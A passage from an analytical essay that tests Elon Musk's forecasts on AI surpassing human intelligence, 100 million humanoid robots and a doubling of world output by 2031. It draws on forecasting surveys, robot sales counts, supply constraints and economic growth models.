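The largest underestimates were in mathematics. Some researchers had expected a major result around 2054. In LEAP's first survey, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

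Most of the overestimates concern jobs, where AI has to deal with employers, customers and unusual cases as well as the task itself. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. So Musk's remark is well supported for tests and mathematics, but much less so for AI's effect on ordinary work.

The resolved questions probably exaggerate how often people underestimate AI. A forecast that something will happen around 2054 can resolve in 2026 only if it happens early, so if AI had been slow, the question would still be open and wouldn't be counted. Questions with a fixed date are fairer because they resolve either way, and the one about the Mathematical Olympiad is a strong example. But the forecasts of scores for the end of 2026 have the same bias, because a forecast can be proved too low as soon as a score exceeds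 it, but can't be proved too high until December.

*AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in its scenario. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Musk could therefore be right that most people underestimate AI, even if some people overestimate it.

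### What the public expects

Musk was talking about most people, so the public's expectations test his claim most directly. LEAP asked its public participants when AI would complete software tasks that take an expert 8 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Their median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. That question has not resolved, but the estimate of 3 hours for the end of 2026 has. AI reached 3 hours before the survey closed, and the public's forecast was only slightly worse than the experts'.

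The public has also changed its mind less. In 2025 and again nine months later, in 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

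The AI Futures Project called its prediction of how prominent AI would become in the public mind its biggest error. The poll it was using showed no increase, but the group suspects the poll was a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year ago.

In the LEAP survey, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. A low figure in such a poll is not evidence that people underestimate AI's abilities, because someone who fears AI may think it is very capable.

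### Why slow forecasts do not make 2031 right

Even if most people underestimate AI, they may not underestimate it by enough to support Musk's date. The median LEAP expert expected AGI about 24 years after the survey. For it to arrive by May 2031, progress would have to be almost five times as fast as the experts expected. If progress were twice as fast as they expected, AGI would arrive around 2038, about seven years after Musk's date.

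Forecasters have underestimated AI progress by as much as Musk's forecast requires. Todd expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years after he made the forecast, and AI came within three points of that in about one year. But the use of AI at work was only 1.4 times the forecast. If the experts have overestimated the time until AGI by a similar factor, it will arrive around 2043. A forecast about all human intelligence covers both kinds of task, and if AI must be better at everything, the date depends on the kind where progress is slower.

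Musk runs an AI company, so he does not belong to the groups whose forecasts were too slow. Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predict for six months' time will happen in 6 to 18 months. If this rule held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Musk's five years would become 5 to 15, and AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence between 2031 and 2041.

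## How to check the forecast of 100 million humanoid robots

Musk's robot forecast is easier to check than his AI forecast because it predicts a specific number of physical objects. By the highest available count, companies sold about 36,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Sales would have to grow four- or fivefold every year to reach 100 million in 2031. By some counts, sales grew nearly that fast in early 2026, but even in the fastest industrial expansions in history, output little more than doubled each year.

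### Which robots count

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a human, but companies use the name for everything from cheap toys to factory machines. The highest count comes from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which published its report on 28 September 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says*, sales of 36,000 robots in the first half of 2026 brought in $540 million, more than in all of 2025. The 2025 total was 35,000 robots. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 count includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models.

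Only 5,000 of the robots sold in 2025, and 6,000 of those sold in the first half of 2026, were both full-size and "embodied intelligent". Frost & Sullivan uses that term for robots that sense their surroundings, understand a task, plan and carry out the movements, and can adapt to some new situations. The 6,000 were a sixth of the robots sold in the first half of 2026 but brought in almost 60 percent of the revenue.

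The figures for one manufacturer, UBTECH of Shenzhen, show how much the definition matters. Frost & Sullivan credits it with 16,123 robots and 620 million yuan in revenue in the first half of 2026. Full-size intelligent models accounted for only 921 of the robots but 590 million yuan of the revenue. The other 15,000 or so brought in about 2,000 yuan ($300) each. A robot at that price is closer to a toy than to a worker, though the true average may be higher because the revenue figures leave out deals with related companies.

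The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) put UBTECH's sales at about 1,000 and the world total at just over 22,000. A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. But ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese manufacturers alone.

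The counts for 2025 differ just as widely. The research firm Omdia estimated 13,000, according to the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). The electronics newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) gave about 17,000, and the research firm IDC (2026) more than 18,000.

| Count | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost & Sullivan, all humanoids | 35,000 | 36,000 | – |
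| Frost & Sullivan, full-size and intelligent | 5,000 | 6,000 | – |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | – | Over 30,000 | – |
| Counterpoint Research | – | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | About 60,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | – | – |
| 中国电子报 | 17,000 | – | – |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – | – |

A fair rule for 2031 would count full-size robots that can do a range of tasks without remote control or a fixed script. It should include wheeled models, because a robot with arms and wheels can do much of the same factory work as one with legs. UBTECH sets the cutoff for full-size at 160 cm and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. Musk expects his robots to do productive work, so toys should not count towards his forecast. But he did not specify a size,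 so a judge should also report a broader count that includes smaller robots.

The forecast is about the number of robots in existence, so a judge would have to add up sales from all years, subtract the robots that have broken down, and add those that manufacturers built for their own use. The last group matters because Tesla has so far kept nearly all its robots.

### How fast sales would have to grow

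If sales in the second half of 2026 match those in the first, the year's total on the broad count will be 72,000. Together with the 2025 sales, the stock will then be about 107,000, because manufacturers sold very few humanoids before that. If sales grow by a factor *r* every year, the stock at the end of 2031 will be:

stock = 107,000 + 72,000 × (*r* + *r*^2 + *r*^3 + *r*^4 + *r*^5)

The table gives the results in millions of robots, assuming that none wear out. The last column assumes that sales rise steadily during 2031.

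| Yearly growth in sales | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Stock at the end of 2031 | Stock on 18 May 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Threefold | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 17 | 26 | 13 |
| Fourfold | 0.29 | 1.15 | 4.6 | 18 | 74 | 98 | 42 |
| Fivefold | 0.36 | 1.8 | 9 | 45 | 225 | 281 | 103 |

Musk's five-year deadline is May 2031. If sales quadrupled every year, the stock of humanoid robots would reach about 42 million by then and close to 100 million by the end of the year. To reach 100 million by the deadline, sales would have to grow fivefold every year.

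Starting from Counterpoint's or Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2026 raises the yearly growth factor for the end of 2031 only to 4.2 or 4.3. Counting only full-size intelligent robots raises it much more. Their sales would have to grow almost sixfold a year from about 12,000 in 2026 to reach 100 million by the end of 2031, and more than sevenfold a year to reach it by May of that year.

Wear hardly affects the result as long as robots last a few years. If sales quadruple every year, three quarters of all robots are less than a year old. But if robots lasted only a few months, most of the year's production would go to replacing broken ones.

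Sales of 74 million robots in 2031 would slightly exceed the world's current production of passenger cars, roughly 70 million a year. The car industry took more than a century to reach that size.

Output of even the fastest-growing products has risen much more slowly than the forecast requires. Apple's iPhone sales grew about 2.2-fold a year, from 3.7 million in 2007 to about 93 million in 2011. American production of military aircraft grew at about the same rate during the Second World War, from roughly 2,000 in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944, while the government directed much of the economy towards that goal. Electric car sales, which started from a base similar to that of humanoid robots today, rose from about 50,000 in 2011 to 17 million in 2024. Humanoid robots would need three times that growth in five years rather than 13.

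Recent growth is the best argument for Musk's forecast. Smart Analytics Global found that sales in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times those of a year earlier, and Counterpoint found that they had nearly quadrupled. But Counterpoint expects full-year growth to be closer to threefold, and Frost & Sullivan's figures suggest that sales will only double. iConnect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports that the research firm TrendForce also expects China's output to roughly double. Rapid growth would also be harder to sustain at larger volumes, because going from 18 million robots to 74 million would take a new industry the size of carmaking within a year, while going from 5,000 to 19,000 takes a few factories.

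### Why Musk expects such growth

Musk argues that almost everyone will want a personal robot, for example to look after children, pets or elderly parents. If a robot could do that safely, demand would probably not limit sales. China's AgiBot charges about $14,000 for a scaled-down humanoid, according to VnExpress' *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. At that price, 74 million robots would cost about $1 trillion, less than the world spends on new cars each year. The argument depends on the robots being about as useful as cars, and today's robots are far less useful.

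He also expects robots to build robots. If each robot spends its working hours making more of them, the stock grows every year by a factor of:

growth = 1 + hours a robot works per year ÷ hours of work needed to build one

If each robot worked 5,000 hours a year and building another took 1,250 hours of robot work, including the parts and a share of the factory, the number of robots would grow fivefold a year. That would be enough for the forecast, and robots building robots is the only mechanism that would naturally keep growth so high for years. But it requires robots that can do nearly all the work of mining, making parts and constructing factories. Robots that only help with final assembly would save some wages but wouldn't speed up any other step.

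Musk's third argument is that robots' AI software, chips and hands are all improving at once. A manufacturer can send a new software skill to every robot overnight, and better AI could also help engineers design better hands and gears. But making robots more useful doesn't by itself let factories build more of them. A robot that is ten times as useful will attract more buyers, but each one still needs the same number of motors, and engineers still have to run a gear for a long time to find out how long it lasts.

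### Tesla's targets and output

Tesla has missed its production targets for Optimus by a wide margin. Musk wanted the company to build 5,000 to 10,000 robots in 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed*. Tesla later cut the goal to 2,000, TrendForce reported. By the end of May, Tesla had built close to 1,000, according to Digitimes, but it then paused production to revise the design. Quartz reported that output for the year was still in the hundreds.

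Tesla planned to build 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026, according to iConnect007's *Tesla Reportedly Halts Optimus Production*. Lambert (2026), citing an article in The Information, reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla built a few dozen a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. If it averaged 500 a week from August to the end of December, it would build about 11,000 in the year, which is less than a quarter of the plan but more than ten times its output in 2025.

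Tesla makes the robots in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X cars. In its quarterly update of 21 October, the company described the line as in "Early Ramp". EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) noted that the update gave no production target. In its third-quarter filing, Tesla lists staffing, component supply and new production technologies as risks to its manufacturing plans in general.

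On the earnings call, Musk said that Tesla had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. He expected it to take at least a year to reach that rate because parts of the design were still changing. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla now plans to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. In early December, Musk again gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the date for large-scale production, but Hale (2026) noted in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk did not say how many robots that meant.

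If Tesla kept to this schedule, it could build close to a million robots in 2028, most of the 1.15 million the world would need that year on the fourfold path. Musk's plans are therefore consistent with his forecast up to that point. After that, the forecast becomes harder to meet, because sales of 18 million in 2030 would take 18 lines as large as the one in Fremont, and 74 million in 2031 would take 74. A large factory usually takes two years or more to plan, build and bring to full production, so companies would have to start on most of these lines by 2029, with little time to learn whether the first one worked.

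### Hands, gears, magnets and suppliers

Tesla has had the most trouble with the hand. Musk said on the October call that fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin does not heal. He also said the robot must not wear out after a month. A Tesla engineer added that the reliability of the custom gears was still a concern.

A humanoid robot moves each joint with an actuator, a unit that combines a motor, gears and sensors. Digitimes reported that the 2025 version of Optimus had overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries. A humanoid needs far more actuators than most industrial robots, and they have to be small, light and strong. According to IIoT World, each humanoid needs more than 40 actuators and about 3.5 kg of neodymium magnets. To build 74 million robots in 2031, manufacturers would need about 3 billion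 actuators and 260,000 tons of magnets. The world now makes roughly that amount of these magnets a year for all uses, including electric cars and wind turbines.

Making enough batteries is a smaller problem. Tesla's 2022 prototype had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, about a thirtieth the capacity of a typical electric car's. Batteries for 74 million such robots would take up only a small share of the world's current battery production. The problem is how long a robot can run on one charge, because it has little room for a larger battery and must stop working to charge unless a person or machine swaps its battery.

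Carmakers can buy most parts from experienced suppliers, but few companies have made robot hands or compact actuators by the million. The Information reported that Tesla's suppliers could not maintain quality at high volume, and that assembly-line workers had to deal with misaligned parts. Musk has called Optimus the hardest product to scale up. New suppliers will not invest in large factories until they are sure of orders, and Tesla cannot place firm orders for parts whose design is still changing.

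China has come closest to solving the supply problem. A Shenzhen founder told 每经网 (*全球人形机器人收入前五全是中国企业 前8个月深圳机器人出口激增超1200%*, 2026) that building a prototype in Silicon Valley takes two months because the parts come from all over the world, whereas a single district of Shenzhen can supply perhaps 90 percent of them. The district has more than 200 robotics companies. China also dominates magnet production and had suspended some of its export controls only until November 2026, according to IIoT World.

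The forecast depends more on Chinese companies than on Tesla. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode (2026). AgiBot alone sold 7,850 to 9,700, depending on the count. Chinese customers bought more than 85 percent of the total, so most of the world has hardly begun to buy humanoids. PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) describes China as strong in cheap and mid-range hardware but weaker at the high end, and identifies a shortage of data as the main obstacle to better AI models.

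Chinese manufacturers set ambitious targets too. AgiBot expected to sell 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). But Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reported that AgiBot had built 20,000 robots in total by September. Even if it had built all of them in 2026, AgiBot would need to build at least 20,000 more in the last three months of the year to meet that target.

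### What the robots can do

Few of the humanoids sold so far do productive work. Frost & Sullivan counted 700 sold for production in 2025 and 1,200 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's count is higher, at about 4,000 robots, with 13 percent of sales going to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Sales in Frost & Sullivan's production category would have to grow about eightfold a year for that category alone to reach 100 million robots by the end of 2031.

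*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the strongest recent result. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's AI models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That is impressive for a real factory, but at that rate a robot packing one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person has to correct each failure, one worker could perhaps look after several robots, but the factory would still need people.

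General-purpose language models can also control robots now. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had several of them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This supports Musk's view that progress in AI will carry over to robots, because robot makers could benefit from models that other companies built for other purposes. But simulated hands don't wear out as real ones do, and a 39 percent failure rate would be far too high for a home or factory.

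Tesla's own robots are further behind. Those in its factories do specific, pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas, according to The Information, and most of the others are used for testing, training and data collection. Tesla has published no error rates or working speeds for the factory tasks, such as sorting battery cells. The company collects driving data from millions of customers' cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practice in an "Optimus Academy". It also wants to give the robots its new AI5 chip, which should enter production in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

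Installing robots seems to get easier with practice. AgiBot needed about four months to set up its first workstation at one factory but only one or two weeks for each copy. UBTECH first aimed to sell 2,000 to 3,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026 and has since raised that target to 5,000. Copying a workstation is much easier than teaching a robot a new job, but if a robot that had learned one job could learn others that quickly, manufacturers might sell hundreds of thousands of them.

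### What banks and analysts expect

Published forecasts are far lower than Musk's. Smart Analytics Global expects sales of 500,000 humanoids in 2030, and IDC expects more than 510,000. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 in China alone, excluding prototypes and robots for internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Omdia thinks annual sales could pass one million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

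If sales quadrupled every year, they would reach 18 million in 2030, more than 35 times IDC's forecast. If sales instead followed Smart Analytics Global's forecast and kept growing at the same pace for another year, there would be about 2 million humanoid robots at the end of 2031, or 2 percent of Musk's lower figure.

The forecasters have financial reasons to be optimistic. Market research firms sell their reports to robot makers and investors, and banks earn fees when robot makers sell shares. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Dan Ives, who thought Tesla could be worth $3 trillion by the end of 2026 in a bull case as full-scale production of its self-driving vehicles and robots began. That production had not begun by October. Even people who profit from enthusiasm about robots expect far fewer of them than Musk does, which counts heavily against his number.

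But analysts can underestimate growth. In June, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 humanoid robots in all of 2026. If the Chinese industry alliance is right, its members passed that number by the end of June. Most of these forecasts also predate the autumn's advances in AI. They largely extend recent trends, so they would miss a sudden jump in demand once robots became useful in ordinary homes. For Musk to be right, that jump would have to come soon, because factories need several years to multiply their output.

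### Sales to watch for in 2027 and 2028

The first useful check will come in the summer of 2027. On the broad count, sales in the first half of that year should be about 145,000 if they are quadrupling, or 180,000 if they are growing fivefold. The table below gives the full-year sales that would show that the forecast is on course.

| Robots counted | Goal | Sales in 2027 | Sales in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
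| All humanoids | 100 million by the end of 2031 | 290,000 | 1.15 million |
| All humanoids | 100 million by 18 May 2031 | 360,000 | 1.8 million |
| Full-size and intelligent | 100 million by the end of 2031 | 70,000 | 410,000 |
| Full-size and intelligent | 100 million by 18 May 2031 | 90,000 | 690,000 |

Sales in 2028 are the better test, because a few large orders or one successful toy could push the 2027 total past its threshold. It also matters who buys the robots. A million repeat orders from customers who have used the robots for a year would be much better evidence than a million robots that manufacturers keep for training or that governments buy to support the industry. To reach 100 million, companies would also need to be building enough factories by the end of 2028 to make tens of millions of robots a year.

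A slow start would be very hard to make up for. If sales on the broad count only double in 2027, they will have to grow more than sixfold every year afterwards to meet the May 2031 deadline. If they double again in 2028, the required growth rises to about elevenfold a year.

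## How to check the forecast that the world economy will double

A judge can check whether the world economy has doubled by using the yearly figures for world output from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank. Doubling output in five years requires growth of 14.9 percent a year, and growth has not reached 7 percent in any year since 1960. In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

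### Real and nominal output

Nominal output values production at current prices, so it rises when the world produces more or when prices go up. Real output leaves out the effect of inflation. According to World Bank data in Statistics Times' *World GDP* (2024), nominal world output in dollars doubled from $3 trillion to $6 trillion between 1970 and 1975, while real output rose by only 20 percent. If Musk meant nominal output, another decade like the 1970s could make his forecast come true even if AI and robots contributed nothing.

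Even moderate inflation would make a large difference. The IMF expects world prices to rise by 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027. If they rose by 4 percent a year for five years, real output would need to grow by only 64 percent for nominal output to double. Exchange rates also affect the total in dollars. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF data, puts nominal output at $128 trillion in 2026, about $20 trillion more than in 2023. At that growth rate, it would double in about 12 years.

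Musk expects prices to fall. Fortune reported in February that he thinks AI and robots will increase output faster than governments can increase the money supply. If output doubled and prices halved, nominal output would not change. Real output is therefore the better standard, and fairer to Musk if he is right about prices.

A judge must also decide how to add countries' output together. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that the World Bank expected growth of 2.5 percent in 2026. The World Bank's figure is lower than the IMF's largely because it converts each country's output at market exchange rates. The IMF's headline figure adjusts for differences in purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries such as India. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also includes a table of figures at market exchange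 rates.

At market exchange rates, the last doubling of real world output took 24 years, from 1999 to 2023. Adjusted for purchasing power, it took 21 years, from 2002 to 2023. Using market rates would favor Musk's forecast if most of the growth came from the United States, which has a larger share of world output at those rates.

### How fast output would have to grow

At 3 percent growth a year, world output rises by 16 percent in five years and doubles in about 23. In the World Bank series, the fastest five-year growth in real output was 31 percent, from 1961 to 1966, and the fastest single-year growth was 6.6 percent, in 1964. Musk's forecast requires growth at more than twice that single-year rate for five years in a row.

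No agency measures world output for a single day, so the closest available comparison is between full-year output in 2026 and in 2031. The IMF should publish its first full estimate for 2031 in the spring of 2032, almost a year after Musk's deadline.

Each year of ordinary growth makes the target harder to reach. The table below assumes that growth stays at 3.4 percent until the year shown and then jumps to the rate needed to double output by 2031.

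| Last year of ordinary growth | Growth needed in every later year |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.9 percent |
| 2027 | 17.9 percent |
| 2028 | 23 percent |
| 2029 | 35 percent |
| 2030 | 75 percent |

If the IMF's forecast for 2027 is about right, the world economy will have to grow by almost 18 percent a year from 2028 for Musk's forecast to come true. By the end of 2029, it could double in time only by growing at a faster rate than any large economy has ever sustained.

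The growth would also have to spread well beyond the countries that lead in AI. The United States and China produce about 42 percent of world output at market exchange rates. If the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent, those two would have to grow by about 26 percent a year for world output to double. Growth is becoming more concentrated. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries account for 95 percent of it, compared with 54 in the IMF's April forecast.

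### What each robot would have to produce

Musk suggested that economic output could be calculated as the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, according to *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026). In May, he told a transport conference in Tel Aviv that robots and AI would make the world economy a hundred times larger, according to NDTV's *Israel Is Number One In World In Innovation* (2026). He gave no date, and even at 14.9 percent growth a year, that increase would take 33 years.

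Musk thinks software alone cannot double the world economy. In his October conversation with Isaacson, as translated by 虎嗅网, he compared language models to whales and dolphins, which have large brains but cannot reshape the physical world because they have no hands.

Readers can test his theory using his own estimate that software would add about $30 trillion a year. Doubling an economy of $128 trillion requires another $128 trillion a year, so robots would have to supply the remaining $98 trillion. Ordinary growth of 3 percent a year would reduce that amount by about $20 trillion. The table gives the yearly output each robot would have to add, at 2026 prices.

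| What else contributes | With 100 million robots | With 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,280,000 | $128,000 |
| AI software | $980,000 | $98,000 |
| AI software and ordinary growth | $780,000 | $78,000 |

For comparison, the average worker produces about $36,000 a year worldwide and about $200,000 in the United States. Musk expects robots to become five times as productive as people. If he means five times the average American, each robot would produce about $1 million, and 100 million of them would be enough. At five times the world average, 100 million robots would add only about $18 trillion, or 14 percent of world output.

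Even that is too generous, because workers' output depends partly on the buildings, machines and land they use. A hundred extra cooks would not double a restaurant's output if its kitchen stayed the same size. Economists often express this with a formula:

output = *A* × labor^0.7 × capital^0.3

Capital means buildings and machines, and *A* is the productivity of capital and labor together. The exponent of 0.7 for labor comes from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). With capital fixed, 10 percent more labor raises output by about 7 percent.

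The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers. If each robot does the work of five people, 100 million robots increase the supply of labor by 14 percent and output by a little under 10 percent. Together with Musk's software gain and ordinary growth, that makes the economy 57 percent larger in five years, which would be extraordinarily fast growth but well short of a doubling. A billion robots would make it 2.6 times as large. On these assumptions, the economy doubles with about 440 million robots, more than four times the 100 million that Musk gave as his minimum.

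The robots would also have to be at work, not just built. To reach 100 million by May 2031, production would have to grow so fast that nearly half of the robots would be less than six months old. Those newer robots would have had little time to affect a full year's output.

### Models in which machines replace workers

Some economic models predict faster growth than Musk does. Explosive growth usually means more than 30 percent a year, about twice the rate he needs. In 2021, the researcher Tom Davidson gave a 30 percent chance of such growth this century if AI becomes sufficiently advanced, according to a review Erdil and Besiroglu wrote at Epoch AI. They themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

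The basic argument is that AI could remove a limit on growth, because an economy can't build more workers the way it builds more machines. A factory owner who reinvests profits can double the number of machines, but the extra machines soon stand idle unless the number of workers also grows. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the owner can buy both the machines and the AI workers. The extra output then pays for more of both, which produce still more output.

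Research strengthens this loop. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, output depends on technology *A* and on capital *K*, which now includes the AI workers:

output = *A* × *K*^β

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(−φ) × (research investment)^λ

The negative exponent means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth keeps accelerating if λ ÷ φ + β is greater than 1. In estimates for the American economy, λ ÷ φ is about 0.32, so doubling research investment eventually improves technology by about 25 percent. Growth then keeps accelerating if β is greater than 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output (β = 1), doubling them and research investment together raises output about 2.5-fold.

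Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology, provided AI workers are cheap enough. They use the formula with the exponent of 0.7 and let investment increase both labor and capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

If the world invests 20 percent of its output, an AI worker can cost at most about $15,000. That nearly matches the estimate based on 2023 hardware prices and Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computing power. Musk's forecast requires half that growth, and by the same equation an AI worker could then cost up to about $40,000. That would leave enough money for a robot body like AgiBot's, which costs about $14,000, though no robot at that price can yet do a typical worker's job.

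The estimate is as uncertain as the brain figure. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 at 2023 prices, and explosive growth becomes unlikely until hardware gets much cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that extra people consume as well as produce, unlike extra AI workers. If the population stays the same, doubling output means producing twice as much per person. They reply that most countries could grow enormously without new inventions, just by giving everyone the living standard of their richest residents.

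Epoch AI later built a larger model, GATE, that adds the development of AI to this loop. In GATE, investment buys compute, compute allows AI to automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Growth can therefore accelerate before AI can do every job.

These models support Musk's view of what AI could do for the economy but not his timetable. The loop can't run at full speed until AI workers can replace people, and Musk expects AI to surpass all human intelligence only around 2031. At 30 percent growth a year, output doubles in 2.6 years. Even with ordinary growth beforehand, such a boom would have to begin by early 2029 for output to double in time. The models also describe growth over decades, so a delay that hardly changes their results could make a five-year forecast wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century but accept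 that it could delay it.

### Models in which bottlenecks hold growth back

Other economists emphasize the tasks that AI does not speed up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

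Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and that growth may well accelerate, although US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. But he argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the great majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes his argument as a case for modest effects in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

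Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned the argument into a model based on the history of major sectors of the American economy. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, a series of online economics seminars at Princeton. But people's productivity at the tasks left to them still grows slowly, which increasingly limits the whole economy. The model can produce explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years.

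The model's results depend strongly on how fast AI takes over tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an early version in which AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Even in Jones's fastest scenario, growth in 2040 is slower than the average that Musk's forecast requires between 2026 and 2031.

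Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much lower estimate in 2024 with a simpler method:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI changes × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and save 14.4 percent of the cost. That gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. The inputs came from studies of early chatbots and are out of date. If AI changed half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a gain of 25 percent, which is close to Musk's estimate for software.

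So Musk partly agrees with the economists who emphasize bottlenecks. He expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence, yet he thinks that without robots it would raise output by less than a third. Unlike them, he believes robots will remove the bottleneck within a few years.

### How bottlenecks affected software

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it undetected.

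The tools ranged from automatic completion of lines of code to autonomous agents. Developers who used all of them wrote far more code, but the gains shrank at every step towards a finished product:

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
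| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They also studied four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones.

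The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help more. It also cannot measure quality directly, and a release today might contain more improvements than one a few years ago. Newer agents could do more of the reviewing, which would ease the bottleneck. But if a 17-fold increase in code yields 30 percent more releases in the industry where AI is most advanced, AI's success at individual tasks is a poor guide to its effect on the economy.

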